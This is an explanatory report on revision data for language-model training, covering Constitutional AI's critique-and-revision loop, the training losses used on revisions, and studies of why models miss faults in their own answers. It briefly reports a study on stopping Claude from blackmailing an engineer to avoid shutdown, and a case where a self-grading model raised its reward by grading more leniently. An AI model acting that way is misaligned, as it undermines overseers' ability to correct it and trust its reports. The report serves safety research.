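# Self-critique and critique from a separate model as sources of revision data

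## What is revision data, and which model can write the critique?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pretrain it by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of writing and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. A pretrained model can imitate almost any kind of document but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, usually requests paired with good answers.

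Revision data is a set of training examples made by having a model answer a request, a critic list what is wrong with the answer, and a person or a model rewrite the answer to address the criticism. It is one cheaper substitute for good answers written by people, which are expensive to collect. The critic can be the same model that wrote the answer, which is called self-critique, or a different model. The choice matters most when the rewrite depends on the critique to locate the fault, because a fault that the critique misses can then pass into the training data, where the next model learns it.

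### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

The classic case of self-critique is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They acknowledge earlier work with very similar methods, but their paper gave the procedure its name.

The researchers started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. They gave this model a request written to draw out a harmful answer, and it usually gave one. They then appended a fixed instruction asking in what ways the last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the same model wrote a critique. A second instruction asked for a rewrite without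 the harmful content, which the model also produced. Each pair of instructions expressed one of 16 written principles, many of them near-duplicates, and the procedure drew one at random for each round. Together, the principles make up the "constitution" of the title. The model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, so the researchers put a few worked examples before the conversation.

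In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a doctor's note to cover two days off work and mentions that he was not ill.

1. The helpful assistant, call it model A, writes the note, complete with a clinic's name and a plausible diagnosis.
2. The critique instruction arrives. Model A writes that the note is a forgery and could cost the user his job.
3. The revision instruction arrives. Model A now declines to forge a note, and suggests that for short absences many employers accept a form the employee signs himself.
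4. A second round begins with a different principle, this time about dishonesty. Model A writes that the form would be false too, since the user was not ill.
5. Model A rewrites again and offers to draft a message asking the manager to count the two days as leave.
6. The researchers store the user's request together with the revised answer. The forged note and the critiques do not go into the training text.
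7. A pretrained model, call it model B, trains on the stored examples.

Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every round, so the partly corrected answer from step 3 would enter the data alongside the better one from step 5. If model A had not noticed that the form was also a lie, both revisions might have recommended it. An error that the generator makes and the critic misses is called a shared blind spot.

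The model fine-tuned in step 7 was a pretrained model, not the helpful assistant that wrote the answers, critiques and revisions. This is explicit in the paper's method sections but easy to get wrong from the abstract, which refers to fine-tuning "the original model" on the revisions. Because the pretrained model had not yet learned to be helpful, the researchers mixed in ordinary answers that the helpful assistant had given to harmless requests.

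Bai and colleagues used a dataset that was large for the time. They had 182,831 requests meant to provoke harm, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a pretrained model. They ran four rounds of critique and revision for each request, for a total of about 731,000 revisions. They then added two answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness requests and trained for a single pass over the mixture.

Crowdworkers who compared the resulting models found the student more harmless than the helpful assistant that had written its data, but less harmless than a model trained with human labels for harm. They found it less helpful than both. Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with preference models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell with each round of revision, which is roughly what one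 would expect when the critic's instructions mention only harm.

Constitutional AI also has a second stage, in which a model compares pairs of answers to provide the training signal for reinforcement learning. This stage produces no revisions.

### Four roles, and who can fill them

The procedure has four roles: the generator writes the first answer, the critic comments on it, the reviser rewrites it, and the student trains on the result. In Constitutional AI, one set of weights filled the first three roles and a pretrained model was the student. This is self-critique because the generator and the critic share their weights, whether or not the student shares them too.

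Nothing forces the jobs to fall together in this way. In the table, A is the model whose answers need improving.

| Arrangement | Generator | Critic | Reviser | Usual student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | A | A | A | A, or a pretrained model |
| Weaker critic | A | A less capable model | A | A |
| Equal critic | A | A different model of similar ability | A | A |
| Stronger critic | A | A more capable model | A | A |
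| Trained critic | A | A model fine-tuned to write critiques, sometimes a copy of A | A | A |
| Rewriting by a stronger model | A | The stronger model, or none | The stronger model | A |

In the first five rows, A writes every word of the revised answer. The critic affects which faults A attends to, but A has to repair them with its existing knowledge and abilities. In the last row, the stronger model writes the revised answer, and a student trained on it learns to reproduce that model's facts, phrasing and methods. This is imitation of a stronger model, or distillation, and it would work even if the stronger model were never given A's first answer.

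In the doctor's note example, a stronger model might rewrite the reply and add an accurate account of the user's rights to unpaid leave, which A could not have given. A student trained on such answers may well improve, but we would learn little from this about the value of criticism, because the student received new knowledge along with the correction. An experiment changes two things at once if it replaces a self-critic with a stronger model and also has the stronger model do the rewriting.

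In practice, a critique can contain the solution. If it reads "the answer should be 42, because the second term is negative", the reviser can simply copy the answer. To guard against this, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which compares feedback from the external model GPT-5 mini with feedback from the student itself, prompts both to write a few short instructions that point out the main error without giving the full solution or the final answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead uses a weak model to comment on a strong model's answers. The comments only have to be useful and not misleading, so that the strong model can make better use of its own knowledge. They do not have to include a correct answer, a preference or a verdict.

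Constitutional AI also involves a little imitation, because its student model learned from text written by a model that had been through more training. But no stronger outside model supplied the corrections, which is what matters for questions about self-critique.

### Three ways to train on a revision

Developers can use a critique in at least three ways, which differ in how much of the critique and revision process the student is trained on. Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the first answer, $c$ is the critique and $y'$ is the revised answer. The expression $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ given the request $x$.

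**Fine-tuning on the revised answer.** This is what Bai and colleagues did. Training lowers the quantity

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_{<t})$$

This sum penalises the student for each token in the revised answer, and the penalty is larger when the student gave that token a lower probability. The penalties can be added because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*), and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

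Neither $y$ nor $c$ appears in the formula, so the student is trained on a good answer with no information about which bad answer it replaced, or why. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe this kind of training as highly effective for imitation but only an indirect way to teach qualities of the whole response, such as truthfulness or safety, unless the examples represent those qualities well. With revision data, the critic and the reviser have to make sure the examples do, because the student learns to copy any flaws they leave in the text.

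**Preference training on the pair.** The first answer need not go to waste. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and trains the model on the pair without building a separate reward model first. Here the better answer is the revision and the worse one is the original:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

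The model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the student stays to the frozen copy. The formula measures how much more likely the revision has become since training began, subtracts the same measure for the original, and rewards the student for increasing the difference.

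The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. At the start, both ratios equal 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the revision becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely, the difference is the logarithm of 4, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.63. The loss drops to the same value if the revision becomes half as likely and the original an eighth as likely.

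DPO also makes a mistaken critique more harmful. If the critic objects to a sound answer and the reviser produces another sound answer, fine-tuning on the revision does little harm, since the student just sees one more acceptable text. But preference training on the pair pushes the student away from the original sound answer.

**Self-distillation.** Here the critique works through the model's own probabilities. The model plays two parts. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe a student that sees only the question and a self-teacher that also sees added context, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

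$$L_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D\left(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x,\, c,\, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right)$$

The bar over $\theta$ marks a frozen copy of the current weights, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each token of the student's own answer, training moves the student's prediction towards what the same model would have predicted with the critique in its context. After enough training, the model behaves as though it had read the critique even when none is provided.

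In the doctor's note example, the first answer might open with "Of course, here is". A copy of the model that has just read "the note is a forgery" gives that opening a low probability and a refusal a higher one, so training changes the student's predictions strongly at that point. Later, in the date or the greeting, the two copies give similar probabilities, so training changes almost nothing.

In this form, the revision exists only as a shift in probabilities along the student's own text, and nobody writes out a revised answer. The method is on-policy because the training text comes from the current version of the student. Other researchers keep the written revision. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers, receives feedback and answers again, and training uses the second answers to improve the first attempt.

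The success of self-distillation depends heavily on what information the teacher is given. Kara and Ersoy trained a solver with feedback from a frozen critic and compared three signals: a plain right-or-wrong reward (using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method), the reference solution, and a critique that followed the solver's reasoning step by step. Over twelve attempts per problem, the stepwise critique beat the plain reward by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. They attribute the gain to the critique changing the training signal only at the tokens where the reasoning failed.

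*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) supports that explanation with a different test. When the teacher saw a reference solution, its reaction at the student's errors overlapped with its reaction at control positions. When it saw a critique, it reacted differently at the two. The placebo was a critique of another problem. The critique also raised the probability of words that begin a self-correction, which the reference solution did not. Some of the critiques came from the student itself, so self-distillation allows the same choice of critic as the other two methods.

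### Does the critique do any work?

All of this assumes that writing a critique improves the revision. Bai and colleagues tested this by having models of various sizes revise harmful answers both after a critique and directly, with only the instruction to rewrite. A preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored both sets. For small models, the critiqued revisions scored higher. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, although the scores with critiques were always slightly better.

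Bai and colleagues found that critiques from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives tips. The first critique is fair, and the first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique calls that answer perfect. The second revision states that stealing is illegal, yet the third critique says the answer should point this out. The fourth critique says that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children, and the final revision drops the legal point. The first revision had removed nearly all of the harm, and the next three mostly rearranged sentences.

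One plausible reason the critique mattered so little is that the instruction to rewrite already specified the kind of problem to fix. The model was told to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and a capable model hardly needs a critique to see that a guide to shoplifting is a problem. But if a proof has an error in its ninth line, a model told to "remove any mistakes" still has to find it. The finding should therefore not be assumed to hold for tasks where locating the fault is the hard part.

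The result also dates from 2022, covers only harmlessness, and comes from models far behind current ones. The scores are for the revised answers, not for student models trained on them, and Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores. They still kept the critiques in their main experiments because they thought a written critique makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect and might help with subtler harms.

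### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic has changed its method and has described only parts of the current one. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which replaces the earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of why the company wants Claude to act in certain ways. In the announcement, Anthropic traces the approach to the Constitutional AI it began using on Claude models in 2023 and says it has "evolved significantly since then". Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. The announcement does not describe a loop of critique and revision.

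*Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, goes slightly further (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, explains there that the model can receive the full document, think about what the document would recommend in a given conversation, and write supervised training data on that basis. In reinforcement learning, the model can compare responses and judge which fits the constitution better. Again, no one mentions a critic that comments on a draft.

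*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes the published method closest to the 2022 procedure. The aim was to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers built a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on a hard ethical problem. Claude drafted each answer with part of the constitution in its instructions. A new instance of Claude then reviewed the conversation against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the data, so this was self-critique as this report defines it, because the reviewing instance had the same weights and a fresh context.

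The rewriting step mattered most. Leaving it out raised the trained model's rate of misbehavior in test cases from about 1% to 19%, not far below the 22% that Kutasov and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4 before such training. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. The model that wrote the first drafts had also been shown constitutional guidance, so seeing that text cannot by itself explain the gain from rewriting.

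The same team used a more explicit critique for another kind of data, synthetic documents about the constitution. A new instance of Claude listed the problems it found in each document and then wrote an improved version, but could copy the original unchanged if nothing was wrong. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) study this sort of document training separately, as a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. Revised answers are therefore only one part of the training. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, credits constitutional documents, high-quality chat data and diverse training environments with reducing misbehaviour.

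Kutasov and colleagues refer to "Claude's constitution" but do not say that their experiments used the January 2026 edition. Their 19% figure comes from removing the review and the rewrite together, so it does not show how much the review alone contributed. They suspect that more recent models could combine drafting and rewriting in one step. They did not test using a different model as the reviewer.

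## Why does a model overlook faults in its own answers?

Kutasov and colleagues had a new instance of Claude review each draft. The reviewer did not share a conversation with the writer, but it had the same weights. Whether a separate conversation is enough for the reviewer to catch faults the writer missed depends on why the writer missed them. There are at least three possible causes, and they have different remedies.

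In the doctor's note example, model A suggests that the user sign an absence form himself, and when it rereads its answer it doesn't object that the form would be false too. Model A may never have learned that such a form is a declaration of illness, in which case it will miss the fault however anyone asks (shared knowledge). Perhaps it would have objected if the user had proposed the form, but it overlooks the same idea in its own reply (attribution). Or the earlier discussion of getting two days off may have biased the review towards finding a way to do it (shared conversation). All three explanations are possible under Bai and colleagues' procedure, because one model wrote and criticised the answer within one conversation.

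Researchers have known for some time that self-critique often fails. In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their own answers when merely prompted to criticise them, except on a few tasks unusually well suited to the method. They concluded that the bottleneck was writing the feedback, not acting on it. More recent experiments can begin to separate the causes because they hold some conditions fixed and vary the rest.

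### Shared knowledge

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test. Six vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) answered five sets of questions about medical images, such as where a finding lies or how many there are. The researchers kept the answers unchanged and asked the same model, in a fresh context, whether each one was correct.

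On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They misjudged 48.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is barely better than chance. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

This could be plain leniency. A verifier that approves nearly everything will approve its own mistakes too, and nothing follows about self-critique. So Jin and colleagues had every model judge every model's wrong answers, with the same prompt and with no author named. That gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 answers. Since all of the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance. They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form, where $p$ is the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer:

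$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{verifier}} + b_{\text{generator}} + d_{\text{dataset}} + s_{\text{verifier}}\,[\text{verifier}=\text{generator}] + \dots$$

The term $a$ is the verifier's leniency toward all answers. The term $b$ is how convincing a given generator's mistakes are to all six verifiers. The term $s$ applies only when a model judges its own answer. The dots stand for adjustments for individual questions and inputs, including questions that a particular verifier tends to misjudge. A verifier that accepted 90% of every model's errors, including its own, would have a large $a$ and an $s$ of zero.

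The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of acceptance, and $e^{s}$ is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds are multiplied when the wrong answer is the verifier's own. It ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models. The probability of acceptance rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to about 3.5, which means the verifier accepts 78% of its own errors. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises them to about 12.8, or 93%.

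General leniency cannot produce this pattern, but a preference for familiar phrasing might. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding correct answers. Models favoured their own correct answers too, but on average the preference was 7.09 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. The difference was clear for three of the six models and slightly reversed for two others. The researchers say that their comparison does not identify the mechanism, so some of the effect may still come from style.

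Jin and colleagues ran a second test that measures more directly whether the model knows the right answer. They hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, so it had no proposed answer to agree with or recognise as its own. In 79.0% of cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. When a separate check rescored 1,503 of these attempts, only 8.3% had reached the right answer. Some of the repetition may come from how the model was set to choose tokens. A model that always picks its most probable token tends to repeat itself when given the same prompt, and Jin and colleagues used that setting in at least one related test.

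Repeated critique also failed to fix most of the errors. In a five-round loop where the generator received the verifier's verdict and explanation each time, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up corrected. A developer who collected the final answers as revision data would be training on wrong answers that the verifier had accepted.

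The domain is narrow and the models are small, at roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison by the same team, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0% is not a reliable estimate for essays or code.

Evidence on larger models is thinner and more mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check individual steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It also approved correct steps more often when they were its own (92.9%, against 85.1% for steps by GPT-5), so part of this seems to be a general tendency to approve its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything correct, regardless of which model had written it. The comparison lacks the adjustment for how hard each generator's errors are to catch, and all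 three verifiers had more difficulty catching errors by strong models.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a system that writes proofs for open research problems. In the earliest attempts, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls. No information leaked between the calls, yet the checker often missed subtle flaws. The paper attributes this to shared habits of reasoning but gives no counts of the missed flaws.

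Their finished system checks each proof in stages, from whether it addresses the right problem and cites real theorems to whether each step follows. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, it accepted 17 of 214, and mathematicians in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. The sample is small, so even if each accepted proof had a one in ten chance of being wrong, all 17 would still be right about one time in six. But the result is very different from the medical ones, and it means that a verifier can work even when it shares weights with the model it checks. How capable the model is and how specific the check is both matter.

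A model trained on its own grades can also raise its reward by grading more generously instead of answering better, because the training objective does not distinguish between the two. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one set of weights writes answers, grades them and learns from the grades by reinforcement learning. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

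### Attribution

A model can also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, and once in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model ended its reply there when the 3 was in its own turn, but explained at some length that the answer is 2 when the user had written the 3.

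Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but from 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. These are errors that the model demonstrably can catch, so this blind spot is close to the opposite of what this report calls a shared blind spot.

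Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, though the word carries no information about what is wrong or where. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

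When a student model trains only on revised answers, each example is one more text in which the assistant is right the first time. The student may well learn to give better answers, but it gets no practice in noticing its own errors.

Two of Tsui's other results limit how much attribution can explain. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and most leading models now reason before they answer. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, which the model might never have made itself. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same model in a user's message, the model caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. The rest are ambiguous, but many are probably errors that the model cannot recognise wherever they appear, since it made them in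 the first place.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim inside a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then supplied an exact copy of the claim from outside, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these formats significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim within the reasoning hardly helped, so the gain did not come just from drawing attention to it. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made things worse, if anything.

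Relabelling the false claims barely changed the final answers. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected none of the false claims in its own reasoning, but still reached the right answer in 70.0% of cases by recalculating without comment. When the claims were presented as a memory, it rejected 86.7% of them and reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases, though 30 problems per condition are too few to confirm that drop. For revision data, relabelling is much more useful if the critiques become training text or a different model does the rewriting, because the error then needs to be named. If only the revised answer matters, these results suggest little benefit. The experiment also starts from a claim already known to be false, while a critic's usual difficulty is finding the false claim.

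Tsui and Chen and colleagues worked mostly with planted errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both where a text appeared and which model had written it. They had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk on a scale of 0 to 10. The models tended to rate the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it came in a user's message in a new conversation. The coding tests covered every pairing of rater and author, and the inflation was concentrated where models rated their own code. Placing another model's code in the rater's earlier turn often made little difference. Presenting a model as the author apparently matters most when it did write the text, so attribution and familiarity with one's own output are not fully separable.

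### Shared conversation

When a model reviews its own answer in the original conversation, its context includes the instructions, the intermediate reasoning and any earlier reviews. This context could help because it records what the user wanted, but it could also anchor the model to decisions already made.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 artifacts: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the artifacts, five planted errors in each (150 in total) and all of the reviews. There were four kinds of review:

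| Review | What the reviewer sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the artifact | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

F1 combines precision, the share of reported faults that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the review finds, and is high only if both are high. The fresh session reported 4.5 faults per artifact, of which 1.4 were planted errors. The second review in the same session reported more faults (5.5), but fewer of them were planted errors (1.1).

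The fresh session's lead over the second same-session review is statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.004). Its leads over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) and over the fresh session that also saw the request (p = 0.057) are not. Song originally reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. When he rechecked the records, he found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of the single review also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output, so he excluded the run, and the lead over a single review was no longer significant. He also found that the fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs.

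The remaining finding is narrow: a second review works better in a new session than in the same one. The comparison is complicated by language, since the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artifacts, and the fresh-session reviews were in English. The program that matched reported faults to planted errors compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so the English reviews may have received less credit than they should have. No condition did well. The fresh session missed nearly three quarters of the errors, even though it had no history to anchor it.

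The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the conversation history from the effect of attribution. Moving the artifact to a new session removes the history and also takes the text out of the model's own turn, so either change could account for the gain.

### Which causes a fresh session removes

This overlap is convenient for anyone who wants better critiques, because one easy step deals with both problems. The table lists each remedy's expected effect, based on how it works.

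| Cause | New session | Answer moved to a user's message, same conversation | Critic with different knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Remains | Remains | Removed where the critic knows what the generator does not |
| Attribution | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Shared conversation | Removed | Remains | Removed only if the critic does not receive the conversation |

A separate critic that reads the whole exchange, including the generator's reasoning, may be anchored by that reasoning much as the generator was. Relabelling an answer also requires moving the text rather than just naming a different author. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model that it, or some other model, had written a piece of code typically shifted average ratings by no more than half a point out of ten.

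Shared knowledge is the cause that remains after the easy steps have been taken. The verifiers in the medical study already worked in a fresh context, with the answer in a user's message and no author named, and they still favoured their own errors. Relevant new information did help. In a small test with 40 images, Jin and colleagues asked verifiers to judge statements about where a marked region lay, for instance left or right of the centre. The verifiers were correct in 48.3% of attempts without assistance and in 57.3% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question. With a true but irrelevant coordinate, they were correct in 44.3%. In another test, outlining the relevant part of an image or cropping to it brought no reliable improvement.

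The same model can sometimes supply part of what is missing. Jin and colleagues also built a procedure in which the model answers the question afresh, identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the new answer from the old one, and then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. Average false acceptance fell from about 71% to 39.5%, but the procedure took about nine model calls per answer and rejected more correct answers. On one dataset, those rejections rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. So the models had some knowledge that they did not use when simply asked for a verdict. GPT-5.5 evidently had such knowledge too, which it used when it checked proofs in stages.

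Training a model to criticise itself might bring out more of what it knows about its faults, but changing the session, label or question cannot supply a fact that the weights do not contain. To catch faults that depend on such a fact, the critique has to draw on another source, such as a reference text, a tool that runs the code, or a second model. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make the same ones.

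## Does a different model see what the first one missed?

Suppose two critics each miss 40% of the faults in a set of answers (the numbers are invented). If their misses are independent, both overlook the same fault in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so adding the second critic removes more than half of the misses. If they tend to overlook the same faults, the second critic adds less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same claims, and it holds for critics too:

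$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\,\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both critics miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the critics jointly miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of the faults, so adding the second critic lowers the miss rate by 12 percentage points instead of 24.

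Some correlation between what two critics miss is hard to avoid, because some faults are harder than others for any reader to spot. Even two critics with no training data in common would probably both notice a wrong sum and both overlook a subtle legal error.

### Which faults stay in the data

The joint miss rate weights all faults equally, but a student's training also depends on which faults remain. In another invented case, model A writes 1,000 answers, and 300 of them contain one fault each. In 200 the fault is an ordinary slip, such as a wrong date or a dropped minus sign. The other 100 share the misconception that a self-signed absence form is a mere formality, and recommend one to people who were not ill. In this example, the reviser repairs every fault the critic names and adds no new ones.

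| | Self-critic | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults caught, of 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Misconception faults caught, of 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) |
| Total repaired | 130 | 130 |
| Ordinary faults left | 80 | 120 |
| Misconception faults left | 90 | 50 |
| Misconception's share of the faults left | 53% | 29% |

Both datasets still contain 170 faults, but a student is likely to learn different things from them. The ordinary slips have little in common, and hundreds of correct answers contradict them, so they act mostly as noise. The 90 faulty answers about absence forms that remain after self-critique all make the same mistake, and the student can lower its training loss by adopting it. If these are the only requests about such forms, 90% of the examples on the topic recommend the false form after self-critique. After outside critique, 50% do, which is better but still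 bad.

But the outside critic's dataset contains 40 more ordinary slips than the self-critic's. Using both critics would leave 48 slips and 45 cases of the misconception, provided their misses are independent within each kind of fault.

This is an argument about what training should do, and testing it would require training students on both datasets. The main studies of different critics measure which wrong answers a second model notices, but not whether a student trained on the repaired answers is any better.

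### Checking within and across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. One model solved each problem. The same model or another then read the problem and solution, reasoned in writing and judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers grouped the pairings by whether the verifier judged its own solutions, those of another model in its family, or those of a model from a different family.

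These models are verifiers, because they give a verdict but no advice. The results are still relevant to critics, since a critic that judges a wrong answer to be correct will usually give the reviser no useful advice.

To compare pairings, Lu and colleagues imagine a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the long run, the share of accepted answers that are right equals the verifier's precision. They define verifier gain as this precision minus the solver's own accuracy:

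$$\text{gain} = \frac{A\,t}{A\,t + (1-A)\,f} - A$$

$A$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose $A$ is 60% and $t$ is 90%. If $f$ is 70%, then out of every 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 28 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/82, or 65.9%, a gain of 5.9 points over the solver's accuracy. If $f$ is 30%, it accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so precision rises to 81.8% and the gain to 21.8 points.

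The measure is also less misleading than a verifier's accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by running the retry procedure on 144 pairings of solver and verifier. Predicted and actual gains matched more closely with up to ten attempts per problem than with up to three.

Gains were smallest when models verified their own solutions, somewhat larger when they verified solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they verified solutions from other families. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking their own solutions. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

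Similarity between solver and verifier had an effect beyond whether they belonged to the same family. For 12 of the models, the researchers converted each solution to an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured how close the solver's and verifier's own solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled theirs, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Embeddings capture wording and method as well as the final answer, so it is unclear whether the verifiers shared the solver's errors or just found its style convincing.

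Training for reasoning widened the gap between self-checking and outside checking. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training. The trained versions were better at solving problems, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. They also became better at verifying answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, a later self-check will mostly face errors it can't detect. This explanation is plausible, and it would make self-critique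 less useful on current models, most of which reason before answering. But the evidence is a correlation across four model families, and counting phrases doesn't measure how many errors the models corrected while solving.

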